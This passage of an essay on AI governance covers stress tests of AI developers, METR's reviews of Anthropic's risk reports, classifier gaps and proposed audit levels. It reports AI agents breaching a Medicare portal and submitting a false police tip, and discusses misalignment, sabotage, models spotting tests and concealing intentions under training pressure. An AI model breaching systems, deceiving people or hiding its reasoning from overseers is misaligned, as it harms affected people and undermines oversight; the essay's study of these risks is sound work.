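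AI companies are also preparing for a worst case, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). Planning for public anger may help a company survive a disaster, but it does little to prevent or contain one.

### What an AI version would need

A stress test of an AI developer could copy the outline of a bank test, but every part would have something missing:

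| Part of a bank test | Possible AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Revenue falls, a thief copies a model, or an agent breaks into an outside system | Agreement on how severe the scenario should be |
| Data | Budgets, computing contracts, incident logs and records of release decisions | Standard reports that let an assessor compare developers |
| Independent model | Outside experts estimate the damage and how managers would respond | A tested way to predict managers' decisions |
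| Threshold | A minimum safety budget, or a maximum time to report an incident | A common unit like capital |
| Consequence | Limits on releasing a model or using it inside the company | A rule linking a bad result to a penalty |

The common unit is the hardest part of a bank stress test to replace. A bank that loses $1 billion on credit cards and $1 billion to fraud has lost $2 billion of capital. An AI developer has no equivalent total from which an assessor could subtract both a weakened filter and a late incident report. The assessor could set a separate limit for each, but someone would then have to decide whether a company that reports incidents quickly should be allowed weaker filters.

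AI developers also have only a few years of incidents, which they record in different ways, and their products change every few months. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had almost two decades of mortgage records and still badly underestimated defaults. Any precise estimate of the harm an AI developer would cause in a bad year would have much less evidence behind it than the mortgage test did.

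Regulators can be stricter when they have a way to deal with bad results, as Judge argued about the public money behind the 2009 bank test. An AI regulator that found a developer unable to control its best model would need the power to restrict the model and a plan for the hospitals and businesses that relied on it. Otherwise the regulator would be tempted to set an easy test.

### Buffers of safety and money

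The most detailed proposal is Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. "Macro-prudential" rules deal with risks that build up across a whole industry, such as many banks making the same bad loans. Mehta wants developers to tell a government coordinator about dangers in the AI they use internally. The coordinator would pass each report to a specialist group with a response plan. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

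Riskier models would also require larger buffers, such as more testing, tighter isolation from other systems or a slower launch. Three measures would determine their size. The first estimates how far the damage from a misbehaving model could spread:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.05 has a score equal to 4% of its training compute. If the company connects the model to many more of its systems and reach rises to 0.5, the score rises to 40%, and the buffer grows before anything has gone wrong. A model in a sealed environment would score almost zero, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for the most capable models.

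The second measure counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. Mehta suggests placeholder weights of 1.0 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for the ordinary customer interface. If fully independent testers spend 1,000 hours on the customer interface, the developer gets credit for 200. It could get credit for 1,000 by paying for five times as many hours or by giving the same testers full access, which is a good incentive to grant that access. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to make it misbehave.

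Companies would have a motive to manipulate all three, for example by describing a model as less autonomous than it is. Mehta borrows a remedy from banking. Banks that calculate risk-weighted assets with their own models tend to choose favourable assumptions, so newer international rules set a floor at 72.5% of the standard calculation. If a bank's model gives $60 billion and the standard method gives $100 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. AI developers would similarly have to disclose both their own score and one calculated from standard tables.

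Mehta anticipates the objection that these numbers could look rigorous and give false assurance. He answers that regulators should treat them as provisional and correct them through exercises. This is reasonable for a pilot, but he has no experimental results yet, so nobody knows whether a developer with a larger buffer would cause less harm.

The three measures also assess a model and its testing more than the company's character. Two other parts of the proposal come closer to assessing character. The first is a plan, written in advance, for shutting down a dangerous model, like the "living wills" that set out how to close a failing bank. Mehta points out that Anthropic's earlier safety policies included commitments to pause, which it replaced in 2026 with safety roadmaps and risk reports. The second is a programme of exercises, such as a simulated attempt by an insider to steal a model,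 in which assessors time the company's response.

A simpler idea is to make AI developers hold capital, as banks do. A regulator might require a reserve worth 5% of revenue for a well-understood model and 20% for one whose behaviour nobody can predict. Shareholders would then pay for risk before an accident. If a company with $50 billion of revenue had an unpredictable model, its safety staff could free $7.5 billion of capital by learning to predict the model's behaviour well enough to qualify for the lower rate.

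But someone would have to choose those percentages without a record of losses, and companies would argue for the lower category. The analogy with banks is also weak, because a bank's capital absorbs losses on its own loans, while much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on outsiders, and money could not reverse some of it, such as a mass poisoning. A reserve might still help even if the percentages are imprecise, because a company with spare cash is under less pressure to cut its safety work.

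### Illustration: revenue falls by a fifth

Anthropic's accounts show how such pressure could arise. According to Fortune's report on its securities filing of 2 November 2026, the company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. Its operating costs were therefore about $17.57 billion. As an illustration, suppose revenue falls by 20% and costs stay the same:

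$13.6 billion − $17.57 billion = −$3.97 billion.

The loss is about $4 billion in one quarter, and Anthropic would have to cut its costs by 23% to break even. The filing disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and many of these may be hard to get out of quickly. Anthropic therefore could not cut everything equally, and managers would look for savings elsewhere, perhaps in staff or outside testing.

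A scenario in which AI companies earn far less than investors expect is worth testing because the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes repeated swings in those expectations. The scenario is not a forecast, and Anthropic's revenue was still growing.

In a bank test, the regulator would compare the remaining capital with a minimum. For an AI developer, the assessor would ask which safety commitments the company would still keep after the loss. Suppose the company has promised outside testers two weeks with each new model, and expects the next model to add $1.7 billion a quarter, or 10% of its original revenue. Each week it delayed the release for testing would cost it about $130 million in revenue. The company could keep its promise more easily in a profitable quarter than after a loss of $4 billion.

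To test whether the company would keep the promise, the assessor could give the finance team the scenario and wait until it has drafted the cuts before mentioning safety. If outside testing is among the first things cut, the promise probably has little influence on the company's decisions. Asking the chief executive would reveal little, because any chief executive would say that the company would keep the promise.

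The assessor could also check what would make such a cut difficult. A contract the company has already paid for, or a rule that only the board can waive, is better protection than a sentence in a policy. Banks' dividend limits are similar in that they apply automatically. Still, the finance team would be cutting a hypothetical budget. If revenue later fell, the actual cuts would be much better evidence.

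### Two slow notifications

Some evidence of how AI companies behave under strain already exists. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times.

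These delays are useful evidence because reporting such an incident to a government is embarrassing and may lead to an investigation. But a long delay does not prove dishonesty. The company's monitoring might have missed the incident, an employee might have noticed it without knowing whom to tell, or managers might have known and waited. The first two would be failures of competence, and the third could be a failure of integrity. The dates alone do not show how much each cause contributed to a delay.

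Nor do two incidents show that OpenAI and Anthropic are slower than their competitors, which may have looked less hard for such incidents.

### Illustration: an unannounced drill

A drill could separate these causes. Suppose a government agency agrees to set up a copy of one of its websites with invented records. The developer's chief executive and one security officer know about the exercise, but nobody else at the company does. The assessors then have one of the company's agents break into the copy, and they time three intervals. The results here are invented:

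| Interval | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The agent enters the website | A monitor or an employee raises an alarm | 30 hours |
| Escalate | The alarm | Someone who can stop the agent and inform the agency hears of it | 3 days |
| Notify | That person hears of it | The agency receives a useful warning | 20 days |

The agency waits just over 24 days. Perfect monitoring would shorten this by only 30 hours, because most of the delay comes after a responsible manager knows about the intrusion. Another company might take 20 days to detect an intrusion and 30 hours to report it. Its total would be similar, but it would need better monitoring rather than a firmer disclosure rule.

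The assessors would also need criteria. Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' safety policies focus on preventing accidents and neglect how organisations should coordinate when prevention fails. He wants organisations to share their response plans in advance, including how a warning leads to a decision. The assessors could then judge a company against its own plan, and a plan that allowed 60 days for notification would attract criticism before an accident happened.

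A drill is better at testing competence than honesty. Managers who suspect a drill can report the staged breach at once and look good, and even those who are fooled may face less pressure than they would after a breach involving real patients. Passing a few drills also proves little about reliability. If a company passes four independent drills, an assessor using the sampling formula for the two-person rule can exclude only failure rates above about 53%. The assessor could learn more from one bad failure, especially if managers tried to conceal it.

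### Why exercises often change little

Even a realistic drill may not make a company better prepared. *Stress Testing Governance* (2022), by the law professor Rory Van Loo, examines exercises that American agencies ran before real disasters. In the late 1990s Louisiana asked for a simulation of a catastrophic hurricane, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) delayed it for more than five years. About 300 officials took part in 2004, although few of the important decision-makers attended.

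The scenario closely matched Hurricane Katrina, which struck the next year. It had 1.1 million people losing their homes and 20 inches of rain, while Katrina left a million people homeless and brought 18 inches. But FEMA had cut the exercise's budget and dropped the question of what to do if water broke through the levees, and the final report came too late for major changes. During Katrina, the agency was slow to send rescuers and turned away lorries of donated water.

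In 2019 hundreds of officials rehearsed a pandemic that began in China. They did not consider whether the government could rapidly expand virus testing, which became a serious problem within months.

Van Loo acknowledges the danger of hindsight and accepts that the responses might have been even worse without the exercises. There is also evidence that intense simulations help in some settings, such as firefighting and air traffic control. This evidence is strongest for individuals, such as pilots in flight simulators, so an AI company's security staff may learn more from a drill than its board does.

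He finds four common weaknesses: the exercises are often voluntary, secret, unimaginative and not properly graded. His remedies would affect an AI test as follows:

- **Mandates.** The law would require tests at regular intervals and make senior leaders take part. In a voluntary scheme, the companies with the most to hide could stay away.
- **Outside oversight.** Someone other than the organisation would help design the test and see the results. Van Loo favours publishing results where possible, though a developer would have to keep some security details secret.
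- **Imaginative scenarios.** Repeating the Medicare breach every year would mainly teach companies to handle that breach. Assessors should also try accidents that have not happened yet, such as several developers' agents failing together.
- **Consequential results.** Assessors would grade the organisation and estimate the harm its mistakes would have caused. In the invented drill, an agent that copied 10,000 records a day would have taken more than 240,000 before the agency received a warning.

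Van Loo thinks technology companies may be good candidates for compulsory tests, because their failures can greatly harm people outside the company. He is less sure about cybersecurity, where companies already have strong reasons to protect themselves and regulators might require too much. This doubt applies more to model theft, which hurts the developer directly, than to slow breach notifications. A developer that delays telling a hospital about a breach may protect its own reputation but harm patients.

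Publishing a grade could pressure managers to improve, but it could also lead them to rehearse for the drill. Repeating the drill months later, with a different scenario and no warning, would give better evidence of whether they had fixed the problem.

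## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Stress tests of AI developers are still mostly proposals, but since 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside non-profit that tests advanced AI, has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. In these reports, Anthropic sets out its case that its models are safe enough. By November 2026 METR had published five rounds of reviews. Its access to the company and its freedom to publish changed a good deal over that time.

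### What a risk report contains

A risk report is a developer's own written argument about how much danger its models pose and why its safeguards are enough. The developer has to combine test results, which make up most of a system card, with facts about its safeguards and reach a conclusion. Anthropic (2025) wrote its first risk report as a pilot, about Claude Opus 4, and described METR's review as a trial of a possible future accountability process. The first regular edition followed in February 2026 and the second in August.

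The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment, which means a model acting on goals its developer did not intend, has eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all of its behaviour and is unknown to Anthropic. Claim 6 is that if such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. If, for illustration, the chance of hidden misalignment is 2% and the chance that the safeguards hold is 60%, the risk of catastrophe is at most 0.8% (0.02 × 0.4). A reader who doubts claim 3 and puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 10% gets a risk of at most 4% with the same confidence in the safeguards.

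Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in this report. It also rated as low the risk from automated research, in which AI speeds up the development of more dangerous AI. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less sure of that rating than before, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. Anthropic also revised its February risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from very low to low, after finding that some of its filters had not been running.

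Anthropic sets the thresholds for its most serious warnings and can change them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such change. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic writes that its models do not meet the new threshold but may give relevant attackers significant help, so they might have met the old one.

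Anthropic removes passages it considers dangerous or commercially sensitive from the public version of the report. Before publication, the company gave one of its own models, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. The model objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment, and suggested publishing an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but still left the incident out. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but readers can learn from its objection that something important is missing.

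The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can demand an outside review of a risk report. According to The Next Web, the trust had not used this power by the time the August report came out. METR's reviews took place because Anthropic agreed to them.

### The first two reviews

The table covers all five rounds:

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the text | METR's conclusion |
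|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, sample data, written answers, one structured staff interview | Review before publication; it made no changes | Agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low |
| March 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto; METR reworded one minor point | Agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak |
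| May 2026, on automated research | A private supplement, plus material from the March review | Redaction and veto; it used neither | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate |
| October 2026, on misalignment | The internal version of the August report, and nothing else | Redaction and veto; it used neither | Probably low, but with little confidence in the argument |
| November 2026, on automated research | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | Risk was low, but models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

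In the first round, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that the company was not withholding anything essential. Relying on these answers meant trusting the company, so METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system. METR interviewed only one person before it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

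In one answer on the list, Anthropic initially indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to conceal them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also records that METR could not verify Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective computing power over earlier models.

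An earlier version of that review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic fixed some of them in the meantime. The fixes are useful, but readers of the published version don't see the issues that were removed.

METR dealt with this problem in March by publishing two reviews, one of the report as it first received it on 11 February and another of the version Anthropic revised in response. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first review. The revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones. Publishing both reviews lets outsiders see how good the company's work was before the reviewer helped, and it takes almost no extra work.

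METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also assessed the five passages Anthropic planned to withhold from the public. METR thought that revealing them would harm the company without teaching the public much about the risk, but that Anthropic could release some information from one of them. This review is a modest help to the public, because someone outside the company has read the missing text and can vouch that it does not change the conclusion.

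Anthropic could have vetoed the March review, but METR's silence would have been noticeable because Anthropic had let it say publicly that it was reviewing the report. This lessens the concern that the veto undermines any favourable finding, since readers see only the reviews that the company allows.

METR's main criticism of Anthropic in March was that its tests for misalignment might be too weak, because models can often tell when they are being tested. METR added that it would have been less confident in the rating if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

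In the same period, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk from AI agents used inside each company instead of the risk from a single model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot.

### How METR accepted a conclusion and rejected the argument

In May METR reviewed the automated research part of the February report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through such research was very low because the model could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's tests of this ability had become too easy, so its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

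Eleven people answered that this was unlikely. Three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR objected that the survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would tick the same box as one who put it at 1%. It also objected that staff read in the introduction that the survey was a main input for "ruling out" the ability. Anthropic followed up only with the people who had given worrying answers, which METR thought could have pressured them to give less worrying ones, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. METR's earlier experiments had also made it doubt that people can judge how much AI speeds up their own work.

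The reasoning also had a gap. Even if AI cannot fully replace researchers, it might run all the experiments while humans choose the direction, which could speed up AI development enormously.

Private material also exposed a mistake that METR could not have found from the summary alone. In March METR had repeated that all five employees changed their answers. It corrected this in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, after Anthropic told it that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR criticised the company for counting a missing response as a negative one. The error affected one response out of 16 and did not change the conclusion.

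METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests indicated that the model was not capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of it automating an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the dangerous ability. A flawed survey might look reassuring 90% of the time if the model lacks the ability and 60% of the time if it has it. A reassuring result is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the model lacks the ability, which lowers the reviewer's estimate only to about 7%. Months of uneventful public use might be 19 times as likely if the model lacks the ability, which would lower the estimate further, to about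 0.4%. Without the survey, the estimate would still be about 0.6%.

METR's review therefore assesses both the model, through the rating, and the company, through the argument. A developer that reaches the right rating for weak reasons might give the same reasons when the rating is wrong. The evidence that convinced METR came from months of public use, so it could not have informed a decision to release the model. If a company uses a model only internally, the public may never get such evidence.

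### Two looks at the August report

In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, with no supplement and no interviews.

The best guess of METR's reviewers was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Readers learn very little from a "low" rating if Anthropic would have given the same rating to a moderate risk. Limited capability also becomes a weaker reason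 for comfort with each new model.

Some of their doubts came from examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which made its monitoring look worse than the published evidence did. The redacted passages had hardly affected METR's conclusions in March, so readers cannot infer from one review that later redactions are harmless.

Anthropic had the right to block the October review. The publication of such blunt criticism is decent evidence that the company does not use this right to protect its image. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

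METR's next assessment, published on 5 November, involved far more access. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration.

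METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents these conclusions without most of the reasons for them. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

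Anthropic has a better excuse for secrecy than most companies, because if METR worries that AI research is accelerating dangerously, it should not want to publish methods that would speed it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

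METR could at least say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures keep readers from mistaking a thin public argument for the whole case.

A companion paper shows why access to the private version mattered. The public version of the August report described a large AI-driven speed-up of Anthropic's research that fell short of doubling. In the private report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but plausibly above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was accurate but omitted how close the estimate was to doubling. METR's *Review of the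 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The November team had much more access to the company than the October reviewers, who published everything they wrote. That access probably made the November team's conclusions more accurate, but it also made them harder for anyone else to check, because the team had to withhold most of its best evidence.

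### The filters that did not run

Anthropic's February rating was corrected because of a failure that none of these reviews found. In May 2025, the company introduced automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. But until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on conversations from the platforms where contractors work with the models to produce feedback for training.

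The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges, or some 400,000 a day. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of suspicious conversations.

Anthropic later used another model to screen everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the 62 that fit neither explanation, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, but concedes that similar undiscovered gaps now seem more likely.

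The filters failed in operating effectiveness, because they did nothing on the contractors' platforms for eleven months. An assessor could have sent harmful questions through the public product, watched the filters block them, and correctly reported that the design worked.

Reading the risk report more carefully would probably not have revealed the problem. Anthropic admits that in February it did not consider these platforms as a source of risk, so the report contained no claim about them to dispute. METR also had not reviewed the weapons sections. A sharp reviewer might have asked for a list of every route by which a person can reach a model and the filters that ran on each.

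An auditor who sampled the filters' own logs would not have found the conversations that never reached the filters, however large the sample, because the logs would not include them. The auditor would have had to sample a complete record of traffic and check that the filters had processed each sampled conversation. If contractors accounted for 1% of all conversations, a random sample of 299 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of theirs.

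Anthropic could also have found the gap on the first day with a much simpler check. The filters failed on every contractor exchange, so a single harmless test message designed to trigger them, sent from a contractor's account, would have exposed it. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could have asked for this test, but only if the certificate covered the contractors' platforms.

People outside a company can also notice problems that its own checks miss. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a separate breach on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had used models outside their assigned work. The company contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it.

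Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer can itself uncover problems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes how it searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests, and disclosed three in July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Without METR's request, Anthropic might have taken longer to find the fourth incident.

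### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions about it. It says it aims to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

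According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), six METR employees have company computers and desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, which was METR's stated goal in March. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require redaction of certain sensitive findings. The November assessment shows how extensive such redactions can be.

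An evaluator working inside the company can follow up on a strange result without waiting for an answer to a written question. They can also see things the company did not think to mention, such as an unfiltered platform. But Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

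The closest precedent is bank supervision. American regulators station examiners at the largest banks all year to read internal reports, attend meetings and question managers, much as METR's team may do at Anthropic. METR has similar access but lacks the examiners' legal authority. A bank cannot lawfully refuse its examiners the records they ask for or send them away because it dislikes their findings, and the regulator can order it to change. No law obliges Anthropic to host METR, so presumably either side could end the arrangement. During the November assessment, Anthropic could also turn down individual requests, although Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected.

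METR has an advantage over bank examiners because it can tell the public about a problem, though it cannot force Anthropic to fix it. Bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential, so the public usually learns about them only after a disaster. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, for example, did not know about the warnings its examiners had given.

Working alongside people every day can also make an assessor too sympathetic to them. American bank regulators move their lead examiners to other banks every few years, and the law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the agency. Similar rules would suit embedded evaluators, whose rare skills AI companies would pay a great deal for.

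### How independent METR is

SE Gyges titled a September 2026 essay "Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?" METR's own documents contain much of what a sceptic would want to know.

METR is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This avoids the worst problem in Gujarat, where the factories paid their auditors. However, METR does accept "significant free tokens", or free use of the companies' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. For the November assessment, it used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data. Large experiments with the best models can be expensive, so the tokens have financial value even though they aren't cash.

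METR's dependence on access is probably a more serious concern than tokens. Anthropic wants evaluators that do not depend on it financially or operationally, but METR cannot do this kind of work unless a developer gives it access. If METR became known for harsh reviews, other companies might prefer a gentler evaluator. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would remove this pressure, but donor funding does not.

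METR also helped to invent the approach it now examines. It developed an early method for tying a company's safeguards to the measured abilities of its models, and many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea. Accountants would call this a self-review threat, because a reviewer may be slow to see faults in a framework it helped to design. METR may also be biased towards strictness, because its staff worry that humanity could lose control of advanced AI.

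METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't avoid. In its reviews, it states what it saw, whether Anthropic could veto the review and, in general, what the company changed. This is more than the public learns about most ISO/IEC 42001 audits, and it lets readers give less weight to a conclusion if they think the terms of the review were too generous to the company.

The content of the reviews is better evidence of METR's independence than the promises. METR has called the company's evidence inadequate and found that it miscounted a survey, and an assessor that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would have written a milder review in October. On the other hand, METR accepted the company's overall rating in all five rounds, and in the first three it never used its most serious grade, the "critical issue", which it reserves for faults likely to change a report's main conclusion.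 The ratings may have been right each time. It is not yet clear whether METR would reject a badly wrong rating, or how Anthropic would use its right to redact if METR did.

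## Auditing whole AI companies: the proposed assurance levels and the White House Accord

METR reviewed selected parts of Anthropic's risk reports, on terms the two organisations agreed between themselves. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed broader audits, in which outsiders would regularly examine every frontier AI developer as a whole and state how much confidence each audit deserves. On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that included a promise to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The two-page accord leaves most of the details to the companies.

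### What the auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to judge a company as a whole by combining evidence about its models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes decisions about safety and how. Hardware matters because training a large model takes many chips. If a company cannot say what a tenth of its chips did last year, it may have trained a model that it never showed the auditors, or it may just keep bad records.

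The audits would cover four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** people use AI to do harm on purpose, for example in cyberattacks, fraud or making weapons.
- **Unintended behaviour:** an AI agent permanently deletes important files, say, or a model pursues the wrong goal.
- **Information security:** somebody steals model weights, research or customers' data, or sabotages a model.
- **Social harms:** people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or a chatbot encourages self-harm.

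The proposal compares this list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The only incidents that did not fit involved other kinds of AI, such as Waymo's driverless cars, or did no very significant harm. The list therefore seems to cover today's problems, but the database cannot reveal dangers that have not yet caused an incident. The proposal deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

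In each area, auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. If they checked only the claims, a company that promised very little would do well. But auditors need written criteria to judge practices, and Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet agreed on criteria detailed enough for frontier AI.

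### The four levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how thoroughly the auditors checked and what they had to take on trust. The authors made the cost estimates themselves and call them very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What readers still have to assume | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off, but not its internals; a few internal documents | The company's statements are true | $300,000–600,000 |
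| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | The samples are typical and the company is not deceiving the auditors | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
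| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections of hardware and unannounced visits | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

These sums are small for the largest developers. One million dollars is about 0.006% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A shortage of experts, or a company's reluctance to show outsiders its secrets, is more likely than cost to limit audits.

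Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and count METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report among the earliest examples. They admit that work at this level would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic had close to AAL-2 access, but it covered only the pace of AI research. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. They guess that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment started soon.

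Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI systems or could help to audit developers, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the work well, but their employers could benefit if companies needed more of it.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that the weights of its strongest model are "protected against theft". Before anyone can audit this claim, the company has to say which thieves it means. In a 2024 report, the research organisation RAND sorted attackers into five groups, from amateurs to the most capable governments. A defence that stops amateurs may not even slow a government. Suppose the company means criminal gangs and its own employees, and that its main safeguard is the two-person rule for copying the weights.

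At AAL-1, a small team reads the security policy, interviews the head of security and gets a written statement that staff follow the rule. The team would notice an obvious inconsistency, such as a policy that requires two approvals and a staff manual that mentions one. If it finds none, it can conclude that the documents it saw for this model were consistent with the policy. It mostly takes the company's word that the documents describe what happens, and it doesn't look for copies of the weights elsewhere in the company.

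At AAL-2, the auditors spend months on the same claim. They pick their own sample of copying records, read reports of past incidents, ask engineers what they do when they're rushed, and try to copy the weights from some of the servers. They might find that staff skip the second approval before a launch, which the AAL-1 team would probably miss. If they found no problems, they could conclude that the safeguard worked in the places and months they examined.

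The auditors could still miss a weak point. If the company keeps the weights on 40 servers and one is unprotected, auditors who examine ten at random have a 75% chance of missing it. A dishonest company could also leave the unprotected server off its list, so that the auditors could not pick it.

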